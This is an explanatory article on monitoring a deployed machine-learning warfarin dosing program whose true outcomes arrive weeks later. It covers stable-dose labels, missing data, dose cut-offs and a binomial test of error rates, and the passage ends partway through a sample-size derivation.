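# Monitoring a deployed clinical dosing program with outcomes that arrive later

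## Warfarin dosing, the deployed program and the delayed answer

Monitoring a deployed clinical program means checking its recommendations against what later happens to the patients. If the program recommends a starting dose of a drug, the check can take weeks, because nobody knows the right dose until the patient has taken the drug for a while and a clinician has adjusted it. Warfarin, which slows blood clotting, is a well-studied example, and several research groups have built dose predictors for it from large sets of patient records. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) describes a warfarin program with a statistical guarantee, along with a monitor, which is code that collects predictions and true answers after deployment and tests whether the guarantee still holds.

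### The drug and the blood test

Doctors prescribe warfarin to treat and prevent clots in the veins and lungs, and to protect people whose irregular heartbeat or artificial heart valve makes clots likely. The body needs vitamin K to make four of its clotting factors, the blood proteins that let a wound seal. Warfarin blocks VKORC1, the enzyme that recycles vitamin K, according to *Warfarin Therapy and VKORC1 and CYP Genotype*, a reference chapter in Medical Genetics Summaries hosted by the US National Institutes of Health. With fewer working factors, the blood clots more slowly. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding, which is sometimes fatal, while too little leaves the patient about as exposed to clots as before, and a clot that travels to the lungs or brain can kill. Around the time of a large 2009 dosing study, the US genome institute NHGRI estimated that two million Americans started the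 drug every year.

Clinicians use the international normalised ratio, or INR, to guide warfarin treatment. According to StatPearls' *International Normalized Ratio*, a laboratory measures how long the patient's blood takes to clot, compares that with a control time, and corrects for the strength of the reagent so that results from different laboratories can be compared. A healthy person has an INR of about 1. For most patients on warfarin, the target is between 2 and 3, and an INR above 4 is a risk factor for bleeding.

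The dose that brings a patient into that range averages about 4.3 mg a day but varies from 0.5 to 15 mg (White 2005, *Impatient Inpatient Dosing*). Much of this variation is genetic. People with a common variant of the VKORC1 gene need less of the drug, and so do people with certain variants of CYP2C9, the gene for the liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down. In the dosing table in warfarin's US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribing information, the expected daily dose ranges from 0.5 to 7 mg depending on these two genes alone. Older patients also need less, because the body clears the drug about 1% more slowly with each year after 55, while heavier patients need more. Some antibiotics and the heart drug amiodarone lower the required dose by slowing warfarin's breakdown. The review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* estimates that the two genes and the non-genetic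 factors together explain only about half of the variation, so the rest can be discovered only by treating the patient.

Clinicians therefore start with a reasonable guess and adjust it. Without genetic information, the usual first dose is 2 to 5 mg once a day, or less for frail or elderly patients. According to the prescribing information reprinted in NDCList's *FDA Label for Warfarin Sodium*, clinicians should test the INR daily until it stabilizes in the target range, then every one to four weeks. The dose that keeps it there is the patient's stable dose. This is the best available approximation of the correct dose, so it serves as the machine-learning label, the value used to judge a dosing program's prediction for that patient.

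### The predictor and the program around it

Before the patient takes the first tablet, a predictor estimates the stable dose from what the clinic knows on day one, typically age, height, weight, race, smoking, a few interacting drugs and the two genes. The best-known example comes from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, whose study *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) fitted its equations to 4,043 patients and tested them on another 1,009. The consortium paid special attention to patients who needed 21 mg a week or less (3 mg a day) and those who needed 49 mg or more (7 mg a day), who together made up 46.2% of the population. Genetic data helped most in these groups. The equation with genetic data correctly identified 49.4% of the low-dose patients, against 33.3% for the equation without it, and 24.8% of the high-dose patients,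 against 7.2%.

Those are gains on a weak baseline, and three quarters of the patients who needed a high dose still went unrecognised. Truda and Marais (2020), in *Warfarin Dose Estimation on Multiple Datasets with Automated Hyperparameter Optimisation*, report that the consortium's equation missed the true dose by 8.5 mg a week on average, in a population whose median dose is 28 mg. They also describe a 2015 comparison of nine learning methods in which fewer than half of the predictions were within 20% of the true dose. How much patients gain is also unsettled. Several trials found that gene-guided dosing did not improve INR control in the first weeks, while a later one found that it made starting warfarin safer. A dosing program built on such a predictor will therefore make mistakes, and in practice it matters which mistakes it makes and how often.

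Bastani's program reduces the dose to one of three categories: low, medium or high. A random forest of 100 decision trees gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the program is the set of rules that turns those scores into one category. It returns "low" or "high" only if that category has the highest score and the score clears the category's own threshold. Otherwise it returns "medium".

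Suppose the forest gives a patient 0.45 for a low dose, 0.35 for medium and 0.20 for high. The predictor alone favours low. If the threshold for "low" is 0.60, the program recommends medium, but with a threshold of 0.40 it would recommend low. So the error rate that matters to patients is the whole program's, and someone can change it by changing the threshold, without touching the predictor.

The thresholds enforce a specification, a precise statement of a property the program should have. This program has two: at most 5% of patients who need a high dose receive a recommendation of "low", and at most 5% of those who need a low dose receive "high". The 5% is the error limit, written ε. Neither specification counts "medium" as an error, so it is a safe fallback. A program that always recommended "medium" would satisfy both specifications but would be useless for personalizing doses. With the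 consortium's cut-offs, it would still be right for about 54% of patients, which is a useful baseline for judging accuracy claims in this field. Bastani's algorithm looks for the least cautious thresholds that still respect the error limit. In his data, once the limit reaches about 6%, the thresholds no longer affect the program's accuracy, which equals that of the forest alone.

### Why a test before deployment is not enough

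Bastani divides 5,528 patient records into three parts: 1,658 to train the forest, 2,764 to choose the thresholds and 1,106 to evaluate the result. The guarantee that comes out of this has a definite form. If future patients come from the same population as the 2,764, then

P(program recommends "low" | patient needs "high") ≤ ε,

and likewise with the categories reversed. There is a small accepted probability, the failure allowance δ, that the 2,764 happened to be an unlucky sample and the thresholds came out too lax. More records can shrink that risk. No number of them removes the "if" at the start of the sentence.

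That condition is easy to overlook because ordinary validation satisfies it almost automatically. The review *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes how researchers usually derive an equation from one cohort, then compare predicted and observed doses in a smaller, similar one. A good result shows that the equation works for more patients of the same kind. But a hospital that installs the program may serve a different kind of patient, or its own patients may change over the years. Both are examples of distribution shift, which is a change after the program was built, either in the patients or in how their recorded features relate to the dose they need.

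Routine laboratory tests look for the two slow versions of the CYP2C9 gene that are common in people of European descent, called *2 and *3. In people of African ancestry, other variants matter more. According to Medical Genetics Summaries, 45–50% of people who report African ancestry carry at least one of five variants that the routine tests omit (four in CYP2C9 and one in a neighbouring stretch of DNA). Dosing guidelines advise cutting the calculated dose by 15–30% for each of the four CYP2C9 variants. Suppose a predictor trained on mostly European records is used in a clinic where many patients have African ancestry. A patient with one of the untested variants has the same recorded inputs as a patient with none, so the predictor returns the dose that suited such people in its training data, which is too high. The software hasn't changed since it passed its tests, and the inputs look ordinary,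 but the relationship between the inputs and the right dose has changed, which can be detected only by comparing the predictions with the right doses.

In an experiment along these lines, Bastani built the program on 2,969 non-Hispanic White patients. He applied his statistical check first to patients from that same group, where the program passed, and then to 2,559 Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, where it failed. The result is useful but rough, because it pools three groups with quite different genetics and so cannot show which of them the program served badly. Failing the check also means only that the data did not establish that the program stayed within the 5% limit, not that it exceeded the limit. The records were historical, so every patient's stable dose was already in the file when the check ran, whereas a deployed monitor has to wait for each one.

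### One patient, from recommendation to label

In his article, White used dosing software to project what would happen to an 80-year-old man weighing 170 pounds who took 5 mg of warfarin every evening. Suppose a program like Bastani's had recommended "medium" for this man and the clinician had chosen 5 mg.

On day 1 his INR is 1.0, which is normal. The monitor stores his features and the recommendation, and leaves the label blank. The clinician can overrule the program, so the man may take a different dose from the one it recommended.

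The projected INR on the morning of day 2 is 1.05, which is almost no help in judging the dose. Warfarin stops the body from activating new clotting factors but leaves those already in the blood, and the INR hardly moves until the shortest-lived of them has decayed, which takes about 20 hours. A very sensitive patient may already have an INR above 1.3, but for everyone else a low reading on day 2 is expected whether the dose is right or wrong.

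The INR rises to 1.28 on day 3 and 1.46 on day 4. These early readings reflect doses from days before, but a doctor could mistake the slow rise for a sign that the dose is too small. An inexperienced doctor made this mistake with the real patient behind White's article. The doctor saw an INR of 1.0 after the first 5 mg and ordered 10 mg, then ordered 15 mg at 1.2 and 20 mg at 1.8. On day 6 the INR was above 9, and the patient bled and needed a transfusion.

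On day 6 of the projection, with the dose held at 5 mg, the INR reaches 2.03 and enters the target range. Recording 5 mg as the stable dose at this point would be a mistake, because the INR is still rising. On the same dose it would level off after about twelve days at 4.7, which is dangerously high. The software estimates that the man needs about 3.6 mg. At this stage a clinician can make an informed but rough estimate of the final dose. In *Integration of genetic, clinical, and INR data to refine warfarin dosing*, equations that combined several days of INR results with clinical and genetic data explained 42–58% of the variation between patients.

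White advises waiting about a week for this patient, with a second, injected anticoagulant for protection, then lowering the warfarin to 3 or 4 mg and testing every few days. The INR again needs seven to nine days to settle after the dose changes, so the earliest plausible time for a stable dose is the third week. It takes longer for patients who need several corrections or who carry the slow CYP2C9 variants, in whom a dose can take more than two to four weeks to reach its full effect. Follow-up tests then have to confirm that the INR stays stable.

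The label exists only at this point. At 3.6 mg a day, or about 25 mg a week, the man's dose falls between the consortium's cut-offs, so the label is "medium" and the program was right, even though the 5 mg he started on would eventually have taken him far above his target. Someone, or some software, must still find the settled dose in his record and send it to the monitor. The label delay is the time from the recommendation until the monitor receives that dose. If a hospital starts ten patients a week on warfarin and the label delay is four weeks, the program will have made about forty recommendations before the first label arrives.

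This patient's label adds nothing to the test of either specification. One specification covers patients who need a high dose and the other covers patients who need a low dose, and he needed neither. The monitor could not determine this on day 1 because doing so required the label, which had not yet arrived.

A hospital that wants to use such a monitor must settle three questions. The first is what to test, including whether the dose a patient ends up on is a fair measure of the dose that patient needed. The second is whose stable doses to collect and when to run the test, given that each label takes weeks to arrive and many will not be relevant to the specification. The third is how many labels it takes before a pass is evidence that the program is safe, or a failure is evidence that it is doing harm.

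## What the eventually observed dose does and does not tell

A stable dose is a useful label because it can be used to judge a recommendation that nobody followed. Most treatment records can't be used this way, since a patient's recovery on one drug doesn't show what a different drug would have done. With warfarin, once a clinician knows that a patient needs 25 mg a week, a recommendation of "high" was clearly wrong, whatever the patient took on day one. Bertsimas and McCord (2018), in *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data*, relied on this to compare dosing methods. They simulated a first dose and a noisy response for real patients, let each method learn from the simulated responses, and scored its choices against the patients' actual stable doses, which they call the "true optimal" doses.

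A stable dose is only a dose that worked in a patient who stayed in treatment long enough for someone to record it, and clinics differ on what counts as stable.

### Where the 5,528 records come from

Bastani reports a dataset of 5,528 patients and, when introducing the dosing task, cites the 2013 report of COAG, a randomised trial of gene-guided warfarin dosing. COAG cannot be the source, because it enrolled only 1,015 patients. The number matches the public file of the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC). According to *Estimation of Warfarin Dosage with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that file covers 5,700 patients from 21 research groups in nine countries, and 5,528 of them have a known stable dose. The share of White patients is also similar. Bastani counts 2,969, or 53.7%, and *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach* (Ma,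 Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports 53.9% in an expanded version of the file. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) also blurs the distinction between trial and consortium data, calling its 5,528 consortium patients a clinical trial dataset.

The mix-up matters because a trial follows people from their first tablet, which lets researchers count how many they lose, whereas the consortium pooled people who were already long-term warfarin users. Someone who bled in the second week and stopped the drug would probably never have entered the file. Of the 5,700 people in the file, 172 (3%) have no stable dose, and Bastani's dataset contains the rest. The 3% therefore can't be used to estimate the share of labels that a hospital's monitor would miss.

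Researchers also exclude different patients from the file, so results from "the IWPC data" may not describe the same people. The consortium's own equations used 5,052 patients, Bertsimas and McCord used 5,410, and Ma and colleagues began with an expanded file of 6,256 and kept 5,743. One of the patients they removed had a recorded stable dose of 315 mg a week, or 45 mg a day. This is three times the top of the usual range and may well be a typing error. They also removed 17 patients with rare variants of the CYP2C9 gene, including some variants that routine tests omit. A safety check ought to include these patients, even though removing them hardly affects an average.

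### When a dose counts as stable

There is no standard definition of a stable dose. The review *The Impact of Genetic and Non-Genetic Factors on Warfarin Dose Prediction* lists the definitions used in studies from the Middle East and North Africa, most of which require three consecutive clinic visits. One study required an INR between 2 and 3 at three tests in a row, at least three months after the start of treatment. Another allowed the dose to change by up to 10% between visits, provided the three visits spanned at least two months. A third accepted an unchanged dose over three tests if the INR at recruitment was between 1.7 and 4, so a patient close to the level at which bleeding becomes a concern could still count as well controlled.

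Other definitions of stability are both looser and stricter. The European Genome-Phenome Archive's *Genome-wide association study of response to warfarin in a UK prospective cohort* describes a British cohort of 714 patients, in which a patient was considered stable after three in-range INRs within three weeks. The clinical digest *Thrombophilia and recurrent DVT* summarises a 2009 study by Witt and colleagues that required every INR over six months to be in range. Because 21 groups contributed to the IWPC file, the 5,528 labels may not all meet the same standard.

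The choice of rule can change the label itself. Here is an invented patient with a target INR of 2 to 3:

| Week | Weekly dose | INR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.5 mg | 2.3 |
| 4 | 24.5 mg | 2.6 |
| 5 | 24.5 mg | 2.9 |
| 7 | 24.5 mg, then reduced to 21 mg | 3.4 |
| 9 | 21 mg | 2.6 |
| 12 | 21 mg | 2.4 |
| 18 | 21 mg | 2.5 |

The British rule produces a label of 24.5 mg ("medium" by the consortium's cut-offs) in week 5, while the two-month rule produces one of 21 mg ("low") in week 18. If the program had recommended "high", a monitor using the two-month rule would count an error against the specification for low-dose patients. Under the British rule, the patient would not be relevant to either specification. Witt's rule would not produce a label until about week 35, and then only if every INR in the meantime stayed in range.

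Reported times to a stable dose range from days to months, partly for this reason. Papers that use the consortium's data usually report a few weeks. In *A Randomized Trial of Pharmacogenetic Warfarin Dosing in Naïve Patients*, 120 of 180 patients reached stable anticoagulation within 19 days, and the average time was 6.0 days with gene-guided dosing and 5.1 days without it. *Comparison of Two Different Techniques Of Warfarin Dosing Determination* reports an average of 7.2 months in 47 patients, with a standard deviation of 5.0 months.

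Biology alone can hardly explain a gap between five days and seven months. The shorter times are also somewhat suspect. White's 80-year-old patient would have been in range on day 6 on a dose that was too high for him, so if patients can meet the definition of a stable dose that early, some doses recorded as stable may be too high.

The timing of clinic visits also limits what the observed dose can show. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients in four large trials had visits an average of 23 days apart, with gaps ranging from one day to three months. Visits early in treatment are often only a day or two apart. A rule that requires three consecutive visits but sets no minimum period spans two gaps, which is about 46 days on average but could be anything from two days to half a year.

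### Patients who never get a label

For some patients, a maintenance dose is never observed because they bleed and stop taking warfarin, die, switch to a different anticoagulant, or move to another clinic. Others take warfarin for years without settling on a dose. In the trial of 180 patients, the researchers could determine a maintenance dose for 155, leaving 14% without one. This share depends heavily on how a maintenance dose is defined. Of the 6,073 patients on long-term treatment in Witt's study, only 2,504 met the six-month standard, so a monitor that used it would have had no label for 59% of them.

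Missing labels have little effect on the estimated error rate if they are unrelated to the program's mistakes. Suppose 100 patients need a high dose and the program recommends "low" for eight of them, an error rate of 8% against a limit of 5%. If labels are missing for a quarter of the patients with right recommendations and a quarter of those with wrong ones, six errors remain among 75 patients. The rate is still 8%, though the sample is smaller.

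Suppose that four of the eight underdosed patients have a clot or a long run of low INRs, and their doctors move them to another drug. Twelve of the other 92 patients drop out for ordinary reasons. The monitor now has 84 labels and four errors, a rate of 4.8%, so the program appears to be within its limit.

The patients who stabilised in Witt's study were more often over 70, less often had heart failure or diabetes, and had fewer bleeds and clots than the rest. People who yield a label are therefore healthier than people who don't, at least under a strict definition. There is little evidence on whether a bad first dose makes a label less likely. In the trial of 180 patients, the researchers obtained a maintenance dose for 75 people in the gene-guided group and 80 in the control group, a difference well within chance. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial compared two sensible ways of choosing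 a dose, and monitoring also has to account for patients whose dose was badly wrong. Missing labels can also make the program look worse than it is, if patients who do well go back to their family doctor and the hospital stops receiving their records.

Counting every missing patient in the example as an error gives 20 errors in 100, and counting none gives four, so the true rate lies between 4% and 20%. Analysts monitoring a real program can't calculate these bounds, because without labels they can't tell which of the missing patients needed a high dose. It helps to record why each patient left, along with the last dose and INR. A patient who had taken 60 mg a week for a month and still had an INR below 2 almost certainly needed a high dose, even with no stable dose on record.

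### Several doses can be right for one patient

An INR target of 2 to 3 is a range, so a range of doses will satisfy it. *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008), which derived a dosing equation from 1,015 patients, found that the dose rose by 11% for each increase of 0.5 in the target INR. Going from 2 to 3 takes two such steps:

1.11 × 1.11 ≈ 1.23

If the same relationship holds within one person, the highest acceptable dose is about 23% above the lowest. For White's patient, who needed about 25 mg a week, acceptable doses would range from roughly 22.5 to 28 mg. This estimate is crude because the 11% comes from comparing different patients with different targets. But Ma and colleagues note that clinicians tend to regard a difference of more than 20% as important, and two acceptable doses for the same person could differ by that much. Clinicians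 have little reason to keep adjusting the dose once the INR is in range, so the starting dose may influence which acceptable dose becomes the label.

The target INR varies in the IWPC data. Most patients had a target of 2 to 3, but Ma and colleagues report targets from 1.7 to 3.3. Two people who respond identically to warfarin can have different stable doses because their doctors were aiming at different INRs.

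A patient's need can also change between the recommendation and the label. The 2008 equation lowered the dose by 22% for patients taking amiodarone. If White's patient had started taking it during follow-up, his stable dose might have dropped from 25 mg to about 19.5 mg, and his label from "medium" to "low". The program's recommendation would have been right on day one, but the monitor would compare it with the dose he needed after starting amiodarone. Changes in diet can have a similar effect, since vitamin K from green vegetables works against warfarin. NEJM Clinician lists diet and other illnesses among the influences on a clinician's choice of first dose, but the usual predictors don't include diet.

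Missed tablets cause a different kind of error. A patient prescribed 3.5 mg a day who forgets one tablet in seven takes 21 mg a week, while the chart shows 24.5 mg. Either number could reasonably be treated as the correct dose. The prescription kept this patient's INR in range at home, but it could be too strong on a hospital ward, where a nurse hands over every tablet.

Researchers can keep some of this noise out of a study by choosing their patients. A Canadian trial listed on Syfrah, a site that republishes trial records, studied people on a stable dose who had an occasional INR out of range. It excluded anyone whose diet or other medication had changed for more than a week, and it let doctors exclude patients with a history of not taking their treatment as prescribed. A hospital monitor can't choose its patients, but it can check the pharmacy record for drugs started after the recommendation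 and mark the affected labels as doubtful.

### Cutting the dose into low, medium and high

According to the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009), the consortium used a fixed dose of 35 mg a week, or 5 mg a day, as a comparison. Its cut-offs, 21 and 49 mg a week, lie 14 mg either side of that dose, so the outer categories contain the people for whom the fixed dose would be badly wrong. Bastani takes the idea of three categories from an earlier paper by Hamsa Bastani and Mohsen Bayati.

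In the consortium's data, about 33% of patients need a low dose, according to *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference*. Since the low and high groups together make up 46.2%, roughly 13% need a high dose. These shares are approximate because the 33% and 46.2% figures come from slightly different sets of patients and treat the boundary differently. Only about one patient in eight is therefore relevant to the specification that protects people who need a high dose.

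The boundaries themselves are less settled than the round numbers suggest:

| Source of the cut-offs (mg a week) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWPC, 2009 | 21 or less | between 21 and 49 | 49 or more |
| *Estimation of Warfarin Dosage with Reinforcement Learning* | under 21 | 21 to 49 | over 49 |
| Ma and colleagues, Asian patients | under 15 | 15 to 28 | over 28 |
| Ma and colleagues, White patients | under 22 | 22 to 42.5 | over 42.5 |
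| Ma and colleagues, Black patients | under 30 | 30 to 52.5 | over 52.5 |

The first two rows differ only for patients on exactly 21 or 49 mg a week, but 21 mg a week is an ordinary prescription (3 mg a day), and everyone on it moves from "low" to "medium" when the rule changes. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024) also puts 21 mg in the medium group and describes its cut-offs as a convention. Ma and colleagues instead defined "low" and "high" as the lowest and highest quarter of doses within each racial group, so a patient on 29 mg a week is "high" if Asian, "medium" if White and "low" if Black.

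Their figures also help interpret Bastani's test on minority patients. At least a quarter of the Asian patients in the file needed 15 mg a week or less, while about a quarter of the Black patients needed less than 30 mg. Because the cut-offs are fixed at 21 and 49 mg, the low-dose specification mostly tests how the program treats Asian patients, and the high-dose one probably depends mostly on Black patients.

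Any cut-off separates some patients who are nearly alike. A patient who settles on 48 mg a week is "medium" and one who settles on 50 mg is "high". The 4% difference is far smaller than the range of doses that would suit either patient. If the program recommended "low" for both, the monitor would count only one mistake, although the two are practically the same. Patients' doses are especially concentrated near the lower cut-off, with a quarter of the patients in Ma and colleagues' data needing between 20 and 28 mg.

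The medium category offers some protection against noise. To turn a low label into a high one, noise would have to raise the recorded dose from 21 to 49 mg a week, and a missed tablet or a change of diet won't do that. But noise can easily change which patients are counted. Suppose 100 patients are labelled "high" and the program gave six of them "low", an error rate of 6%. If two of those six had settled on 48 mg instead of 49, they would drop out of the calculation, leaving four errors among 98 patients, or 4.1%, so a difference of 1 mg a week in two patients' records would move the program across the limit.

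One remedy is to record the dose in milligrams as well as the category. The monitor can then repeat its calculation with the cut-offs moved by 10% in each direction. If the result changes, it reflects the choice of cut-offs rather than the program's behaviour.

### Records that keep every visit

The IWPC file records each patient's final dose and sometimes an INR, but it has little information about the doses that failed along the way, which limits what can be learned from it. *Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules* (2023) used data from 1,780 patients with both a final dose and an INR to estimate the best dose for different kinds of patient. The method correctly found that people with the sensitive gene variants need less warfarin. It also suggested a higher dose for Asian patients, which is hard to reconcile with their generally lower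 doses in the same consortium's data.

The trial records used by Fatemi and colleagues are much richer. They cover 28,444 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and include adverse clinical events as well as the dose and INR at every visit, with about 27 visits per patient over an average of 605 days. With these data, a researcher could apply the three-week, two-month and six-month rules to the same patients and count how many change category and how many lose their label. The researcher could also check what happened to patients who never reached a stable dose, which is necessary to judge whether missing labels are hiding the program's errors.

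Visit records can also be used to estimate a patient's INR between tests. Fatemi and colleagues assume that it moves in a straight line between visits. If it was 1.8 on one visit and 2.8 twenty days later, it would have crossed 2.0 on day 4, and the patient would have spent 16 of the 20 days in range. A label could then be the dose on which a patient spent the most time in range, so that one stray reading would not disqualify an otherwise suitable dose. The straight line is only a guess, though, and would miss a brief spike between two normal tests.

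These records could help a hospital running a program like Bastani's choose a definition of stability, but the hospital could not use them to test a gene-based predictor. The patient features that Fatemi and colleagues list include sex, region, smoking and several illnesses and drugs, but no genes. A committee also decides who gets access to the records, whereas anyone can download the IWPC file.

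## Testing the program's error rate against observed doses

Once a hospital has chosen its definition of a stable dose, it can compare each patient's label with the program's recommendation, count the errors and decide whether there are few enough. Bastani gives both the warfarin program and its monitor as short listings in a Python-like language. The property in the listings differs from the one he goes on to evaluate, which is one reason to read them line by line.

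### The program

The function `predict_warfarin_dose` takes a patient's features, `x`, and an optional input, `y_true`, which is the dose category the patient turned out to need. The algorithm uses old records, which include `y_true`, to choose the thresholds. For a new patient, `y_true` is empty.

The first line keeps the category with the highest of the forest's three scores. The second line returns "low" if that category is "low" and its score is at least the threshold `??1`, which is a hole, or a blank that the algorithm later fills with a number. The third line does the same for "high" with a separate hole, `??2`, and the last line returns "medium" otherwise.

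The three scores are probabilities that add up to 1, so the highest is always at least one third. A threshold of one third or less therefore has no effect, and if a category's threshold is above 1, the program never recommends that category.

With two thresholds, the algorithm can have a stricter limit for one type of error than for the other. The listing sets both limits at 5%, but a hospital that feared bleeding more than clots could set them differently.

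Each threshold has an annotation. For "low", it is `{y_true != 'high'} [|, 0.05]`. The braces contain a statement about the patient's true category. The square brackets contain a vertical bar, the usual sign for a conditional probability, and the error limit. The annotation specifies the property that the algorithm must ensure the finished threshold has. It does not affect what the program recommends for a new patient.

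### The monitor and its assertion

The second function, `monitor_correctness`, runs after deployment. It ranks the three categories again and then calls `obtain_result(x)`, which returns the dose category eventually observed for that patient. If the forest ranked "low" first, the function makes an assertion about the first threshold. If it ranked "high" first, the assertion is about the second. Holes with the same number receive the same value in both listings, so the monitor checks the thresholds that the program is using.

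In most programming languages, an assertion checks a condition every time the code runs and stops the program if the condition is false. That doesn't work for a statement about 95% of patients, since one patient can neither confirm nor refute it. Bastani instead uses a probabilistic assertion, written `passert`, which he takes from 2014 work by Sampson and colleagues. Each call adds one case to a collection, and the monitor tests the proportion of all collected cases that meet the condition.

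Most of the practical difficulty is in implementing `obtain_result`. Bastani also applies this kind of monitor to an image classifier, in which a fast neural network screens pictures and the monitor checks its answers against those of a slower, more accurate network. That monitor can get a label at any time by running the slower network on the same picture, which it does for about one picture in a hundred. In the warfarin program, getting a label takes weeks of follow-up, so a real implementation has to store the recommendation and finish the calculation when the label arrives.

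In the image example, Bastani explains that the comparison with the threshold must hold in at least 95% of the cases where the statement in braces is true. Under this reading, the printed warfarin assertion requires at least 95% of patients who do not need a high dose to have a "low" score above the threshold. It places no requirement on the scores of patients who do need a high dose, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to lower the threshold until nearly everyone scores above it.

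This is probably a mix-up between two notations. Elsewhere in the paper, Bastani uses an arrow instead of the bar to mean that the statement in braces must be true whenever a score clears its threshold. With an arrow, the warfarin annotation would mean that a patient whose "low" score clears the threshold does not need a high dose, which is at least the right idea.

His evaluation measures the two error rates in the specifications given earlier, low doses among patients who need high ones and high doses among patients who need low ones, and reports the larger. This makes clear that these rates are the intended property, so a monitor should test them.

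The monitor's `if` statements can also change the denominator of the error rate. Suppose 130 patients need a high dose, the forest's top category is "low" for ten of them, and five of those ten meet the threshold. Under the evaluation's definition, the error rate is 5 out of 130, or 3.8%. But the listing reaches its first assertion only for patients whose top category is "low", so a programmer who copied it literally would calculate 5 out of 10, or 50%.

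A version that matches the evaluation has to start from the label:

```
when a patient's label arrives:
    if label is "high":
        n_high = n_high + 1
        if recommendation was "low":
            errors_high = errors_high + 1
    if label is "low":
        n_low = n_low + 1
        if recommendation was "high":
            errors_low = errors_low + 1
```

If a patient needed a high dose and the program recommended "medium", `n_high` goes up by one but no error is counted. A patient who needed a medium dose doesn't change any of the four numbers, whatever the program recommended.

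### Errors among relevant patients and errors among all patients

The bar gives a conditional guarantee that, among patients who need a high dose, at most 5% are recommended a low one. The arrow instead requires the implication "if this patient needs a high dose, the recommendation is not low" to be true for at least 95% of all patients. Patients who don't need a high dose count as successes, because the implication is automatically true for them.

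This matters a lot when the relevant group is small. *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, the paper by Hamsa Bastani and Mohsen Bayati that is the source of the three categories, puts 13% of the consortium's patients in the high-dose group, about 130 in every 1,000. Suppose the program recommends a low dose to 39 of those 130. That is 30% of the people the specification is meant to protect, but only 3.9% of all patients, so the implication guarantee holds. It would still hold with 50 errors, or 38% of the group.

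The same paper contains a milder real example. Its authors tested an algorithm that learns to choose doses as patients arrive one after another, and clinicians told them they were worried that it might give some people a much worse dose than a doctor would. A doctor who starts everyone on a medium dose is never wrong by two categories. The authors therefore tabulated the algorithm's choices after 5,000 patients:

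| Dose needed | Share of patients | Given low | Given medium | Given high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

They report a 0.7% chance that a patient receives a dose two categories away from the right one. This is an average over everybody:

0.33 × 1% + 0.13 × 3% ≈ 0.7%

Among patients who needed a high dose, the rate was 3%, about four times as large. Both rates are below 5%, so the average does not hide an alarming rate here, but 3% is the relevant figure for someone who needs a high dose.

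The table also shows that the two specifications leave out many of the algorithm's errors. The algorithm gave a high dose to only 7% of the patients who needed one and a medium dose to 90% of them, but neither specification counts "medium" as an error. They also leave out the 14% of medium-dose patients who were given a low dose, almost 8% of all patients. Overall, the algorithm chose the right category about 65% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing "medium". A monitor that tests only the specifications would not detect the loss of that advantage.

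Bastani needs the implication guarantee for programs that combine several machine-learning components, because error rates measured over all inputs can be added together. If a program uses three components three times each and may be wrong at most 5% of the time, it is enough to keep each component's error rate to a ninth of that, about 0.56%. Rates measured among different groups of patients can't be added this way.

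Testing the error rate among all patients takes about as many patients as testing the high-dose group directly, if the hospital wants the same protection for that group. Every label counts towards the overall limit, whereas only one in eight counts towards the high-dose specification, but the overall limit has to be much lower. To limit errors to 5% of high-dose patients, who make up 13% of the total, the hospital would have to set the overall limit at 0.13 × 5%, or 0.65%, and confirming such a small rate takes many more labels. The converted limit would also depend on the mix of patients. If only 6.5% of them needed a high dose, an overall limit of 0.65% would allow errors in 10% of that group.

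### The binomial test

The monitor has labels for n relevant patients and has counted L errors among them. Even if L/n is below 5%, the program may simply have been lucky, so the test requires a count that would be improbable for a program whose error rate was exactly at the limit. The program passes if L ≤ k, where k is the largest whole number h for which

Σ_{i=0..h} C(n,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{n−i} ≤ δ

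C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i patients out of n. Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly i errors when the true error rate is ε, so the sum is the probability of h errors or fewer.

Suppose there are 100 relevant patients, and ε and δ are both 0.05. A program with an error rate of exactly 5% would make no errors with probability 0.6% and exactly one with probability 3.1%. These add up to 3.7%, which is below δ. Including the 8.1% probability of exactly two errors raises the total to 11.8%, which is above δ, so k is 1. A program that makes two errors in 100 does not pass, even though its observed rate is only 2%, because a program with a 5% error rate would do at least that well about one time in eight.

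A program whose error rate p is above the limit ε passes with probability at most δ. To prove this, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each relevant patient and record an error whenever the number is below the error rate. With the same draws, raising the rate from ε to p can turn correct recommendations into errors but never the reverse. The probability of k errors or fewer is therefore no higher at p than at ε, and we chose k so that this probability is at most δ at ε.

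This argument does not depend on how the random forest works or how its scores are distributed, so the hospital could use the same test with any other predictor. It does require the relevant patients to be independent draws from one population, which would fail if, for instance, a patient who started warfarin twice were counted twice. The thresholds must have been chosen using other patients. The hospital must also decide when to test without looking at the errors so far, because if it keeps testing until the program passes, an unsafe program has many chances to pass by luck.

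δ is easy to misread as the probability that a program which has passed is unsafe. Suppose hospitals test 100 programs, of which 90 are slightly over the limit and pass 5% of the time, while the other ten are good and pass half the time. On average, 4.5 unsafe programs and five good ones will pass, so nearly half of the passes will belong to unsafe programs. If only ten of the 100 were unsafe, the figure would be about 1%. The test controls how often an unsafe program passes, and what a pass says about a particular program also depends on how plausible it was that the program was safe in the first place.

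### How many patients a pass requires

The smallest sample that can produce a pass is one with no errors in it. In that case only the first term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes (1−ε)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε)

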